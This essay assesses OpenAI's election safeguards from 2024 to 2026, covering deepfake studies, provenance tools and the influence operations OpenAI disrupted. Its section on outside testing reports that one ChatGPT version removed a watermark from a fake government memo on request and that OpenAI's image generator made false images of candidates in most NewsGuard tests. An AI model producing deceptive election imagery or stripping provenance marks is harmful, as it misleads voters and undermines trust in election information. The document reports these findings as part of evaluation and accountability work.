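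In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora's app, website and API, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported. The company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API, both before the US midterms. The closure removed a risk to those elections, but there is little reason to think election policy prompted it.

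OpenAI also changed its rules on campaigning. In January 2024 it barred people from building applications for political campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how well its tools could persuade individuals. By 2026 it allowed campaigns to use its products for internal briefings, everyday writing and translation, but still prohibited mass campaign messages for or against a candidate. Bernard pointed out that the permitted uses didn't match OpenAI's formal policy, which still banned any use for political campaigning.

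OpenAI's provenance tools, by contrast, improved. In its May 2026 plan, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company added Google's SynthID watermark, which can survive screenshots, to the metadata it already attached to images. It also previewed a public website where anyone can check a picture for either signal. These changes address two of the main weaknesses of 2024, the fragile metadata and the classifier that voters could not use.

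In an update on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT now responded to requests for images of election interference with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. The Brennan Center provided a rare outside check by testing image generators earlier in the year and again that month. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round but consistently produced cartoons in the second. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo, while a faster version removed it on request. By October, the faster version would draw only a cartoon of the memo, and the slower one refused altogether. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) covered six image generators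 and found real improvement in safety in only one company's.

A week later, however, NewsGuard published a test in which OpenAI's new image generator made false images about midterm candidates in 80% of cases (NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026)). The prompts and candidates differed from CCDH's, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, the pattern had roughly reversed since February 2024, when ChatGPT blocked every fake image of a candidate but made convincing images of fraud more than half the time.

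## Studies of AI deception in the 2024 elections

Researchers who tracked AI fakes during the 2024 elections found fewer than many people had feared, and no good evidence that any of them changed a national result. These findings provide little information about OpenAI, because the two best-known studies looked at AI fakes in general, and the only detailed account of how people misused OpenAI's models came from OpenAI.

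### How many fakes went viral

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It published three reports on elections in 2024. The first, in May, covered 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. It found AI-enabled interference in 19 of them, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024), though that number could still rise because some of the elections had not yet taken place.

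The second report covered the summer's elections in Europe. CETaS confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

These counts cover prominent cases. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell, CETaS's lead author on elections, told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the centre had monitored published material about uses of AI in the UK campaign. He described xenophobic AI images posted on Facebook by networks linked to the Russian state, deepfakes of politicians that British users had made to provoke people online, and pornographic deepfakes of female politicians. Most of his examples came from news reports. This kind of monitoring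 could easily have missed a fake that circulated only in a private WhatsApp group.

In its third report, in November, CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation in the US campaign, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). Smears of candidates were the most common type. CETaS also found bot accounts with links to Russia and China, fake US news sources with links to Russia and Iran, and false celebrity endorsements.

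CETaS commissioned an analysis of how three of the best-known US deepfakes spread. One was a parody video of Kamala Harris, and sharing of it peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none showed signs of being a bot. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Its top ten amplifiers included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation, all of which were reporting that it was fake.

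OpenAI could have done little about these fakes once they existed. Any question Musk's repost raises under the accord is about how X, another signatory, dealt with fakes on its platform.

*Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) reported that CETaS found no measurable effect from AI deception on the US result. Stockwell told the committee that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on results across 2024 as a whole. He gave two main reasons: AI produced much less misleading content than sources such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them. In one survey, 48% of US respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

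Researchers could still have missed a small effect. To detect one, they would need to know who saw a fake and how those people would otherwise have voted, and the platforms hold most of the data on who saw what.

CETaS was more worried about trust. Some voters could not tell whether election material was real, and others dismissed real material as fake. In the US, people claimed that Joe Biden's televised address about leaving the race was a deepfake because his skin looked the wrong colour. In the UK, a candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, which started a false rumour that he did not exist, and he then received online abuse. OpenAI's labels would have been little help in either case.

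The centre's recommendations follow a piece of disinformation from its creation to its audience:

- **Creation:** The government should review defamation, privacy and election law, and attach provenance records to its own digital content.
- **Spread:** The government should coordinate benchmarks for deepfake detectors. The media regulator Ofcom should write a code of conduct on disinformation, and the Electoral Commission should expand its guidance to parties on using AI.
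- **Engagement:** The press regulator should advise journalists on how to cover viral disinformation, so that they don't spread it further.
- **Society:** Schools should teach digital literacy, and platforms should give trusted researchers data on disinformation campaigns.

None of these measures specifically targets companies that make AI models. Stockwell does not mention the accord or OpenAI in his article or his evidence to Parliament, so his findings are not an assessment of whether the company kept its pledges.

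After the accord had expired, CETaS published *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), which described financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated disinformation in that year's elections. It also warned that people were planting false data for chatbots to pick up. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, withdrawing and announcing that the vote was cancelled. The head of the UK's Electoral Commission said a similar fake would move a significant number of votes in Britain (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*).

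### Whether the forgers needed AI

In December 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed all 78 cases in a database that the magazine WIRED had compiled of AI use in elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases, or 53% of the 74 that were not financial scams. Many of the 39 were ordinary campaigning. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages that a clone of his voice read to voters.

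"Not deceptive" did not mean harmless, however. Kapoor and Narayanan put wrong answers from chatbots in this group because nobody had meant to mislead.

For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars, for instance to hire a voice actor or a Photoshop expert. Many people spent even less. Someone slowed down a recording of Harris so that she seemed to slur her words, and someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the US election, found that "cheap fakes" like these were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

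If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, OpenAI's refusal to generate images of Trump or Harris was only a minor obstacle to a determined forger, and the company could have kept every pledge and still prevented little deception.

Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence has limits, some of which they acknowledged. The database may have missed many cases, since a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, although that list went back to September 2023. Neither list would include a fake that nobody recognised. Estimating the cost of one fake at a time also ignores volume, where AI has made a difference. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the research firm Graphika, concluded that influence campaigns now produce material faster and on a larger scale. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the hard part of spreading misinformation has always been getting people to see it,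 and that AI does not make this cheaper.

### The operations OpenAI disrupted

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five influence operations in three months, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described how the operations used its models to write comments and articles, translate text and invent biographies for fake accounts. By October it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year, including hackers and spammers. Four of them had produced election content, according to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024).

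| Operation | Election content | What OpenAI reported about it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Zeno, run by an Israeli company | Comments about India's election | OpenAI disrupted this activity less than 24 hours after it began |
| A2Z, from the US, which mostly praised Azerbaijan | Comments about the European Parliament elections in France, and about politics in several other countries | The most popular X account it identified had 222 followers |
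| A network in Rwanda | Thousands of posts on X supporting the ruling party | No post it found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares |
| STORM-2035, from Iran | Articles and comments about the US election, posing as supporters of both sides | Most posts got few or no likes, shares or comments |

OpenAI rated all four influence operations in category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. After the US vote, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of US election operations going viral or building lasting audiences through its models.

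The deceptive activity that spread furthest was a hoax about AI. An X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credit while arguing for Trump. OpenAI found that its models had not produced the message and that a person had apparently written it.

The four election operations mainly produced text, which the accord did not cover. A2Z also posted images, but they were in the style of 1930s posters, and OpenAI thought they were meant to attract attention rather than deceive. Very little of what OpenAI described would therefore count as deceptive AI election content. Its threat work was probably its most substantial contribution to protecting the 2024 elections, but most of it went beyond what OpenAI had promised at Munich. The work most closely matches commitment 5, on sharing with other companies, because OpenAI passed information about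 the operations to its peers. Its investigators also ran some of the Iranian accounts' images through the DALL·E 3 detection classifier, which indicated that OpenAI's services had not made them. The images were about beauty rather than the elections, but the check is a documented use of the classifier outside a test.

OpenAI is the only source for most of these figures, though outsiders supplied some of the leads. By OpenAI's account, researchers at Clemson University had already reported on the Rwandan network, and Microsoft had exposed some of the Iranian websites. Meta later confirmed that an Instagram account OpenAI had found belonged to an Iranian campaign it already knew. This is good evidence that at least two of the operations were real, but it doesn't confirm how much of their material came from ChatGPT or that few people saw it. Meta was similarly calm about AI in its own threat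 report that May, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, but it had also signed the accord and had its own reputation to protect.

OpenAI's figures also covered only the operations it caught, so they would have left out well-hidden ones. According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026), the Breakout Scale suits operations that aim to go viral but is less useful for others. An operation that misled 300 voters in a close local race would score low even if it changed the result.

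### Why quiet elections prove little about the pledges

The lack of serious disruption from AI in the 2024 elections does not by itself show that the companies kept their promises to protect them. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gave AI labs and public policies some of the credit for the lack of disruption. The Munich Security Conference's own analysts, Carr and Köhler (2024), found in *AI-pocalypse Now* that AI disinformation was both less common and less effective than people had expected.

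A quiet election is weak evidence that OpenAI kept its pledges unless breaking them would have made trouble much more likely. Suppose a quiet election was 90% likely if OpenAI kept its pledges and 85% likely if it ignored them. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI had kept them should raise that estimate to only about 51% after a quiet election. The real percentages are unknown, but there are several reasons to think they were close.

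Forgers had tools other than OpenAI's. Midjourney was still generating misleading pictures of politicians in June 2024, yet CETaS confirmed only 16 viral cases in the UK election a few weeks later, so OpenAI's refusals can't be the main reason for that low number. Weak demand for fakes and the difficulty of getting anyone to look at them are better explanations.

OpenAI's safeguards had some effect. After it banned A2Z in early June, the accounts it had identified stopped posting throughout the EU, UK and French election periods. Some started again in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models. The ban seems to have caused the pause, but at least some of the operators probably switched to another company's model.

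The best-known fake of the year was the robocall that imitated Biden's voice in New Hampshire in January 2024. A New Orleans street magician said he made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man who arranged the calls $6 million.

None of this counts against OpenAI. The calls went out before the accord existed, and OpenAI was not selling a voice-cloning tool to the public, so the magician almost certainly used another company's. Even if the calls had gone out in October, they would not have been evidence about DALL·E's refusals or image labels. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) noted that methods for labelling AI audio were also less developed than those for images when the companies signed. For the same reasons, OpenAI deserves little credit if nobody made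 voice-cloned calls on a similar scale again.

The Brennan Center accepted that no direct evidence showed AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election, but argued that looking only at immediately measurable effects misses a deeper threat to democracy. It cited deepfake robocalls and chatbot-driven misinformation as signs that AI was already damaging the information voters rely on, and expected the tactics of 2024 to be just the beginning. The center's Lawrence Norden later told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials were increasingly facing threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI was part of the problem.

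This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the results settle the matter, and CETaS's findings on trust support it. But like the argument it answers, it is not specific to OpenAI. To blame or credit the company, someone would have to find out which fakes came from its tools. OpenAI could have done part of this by running the year's viral images through its classifier and publishing how many came from DALL·E 3.
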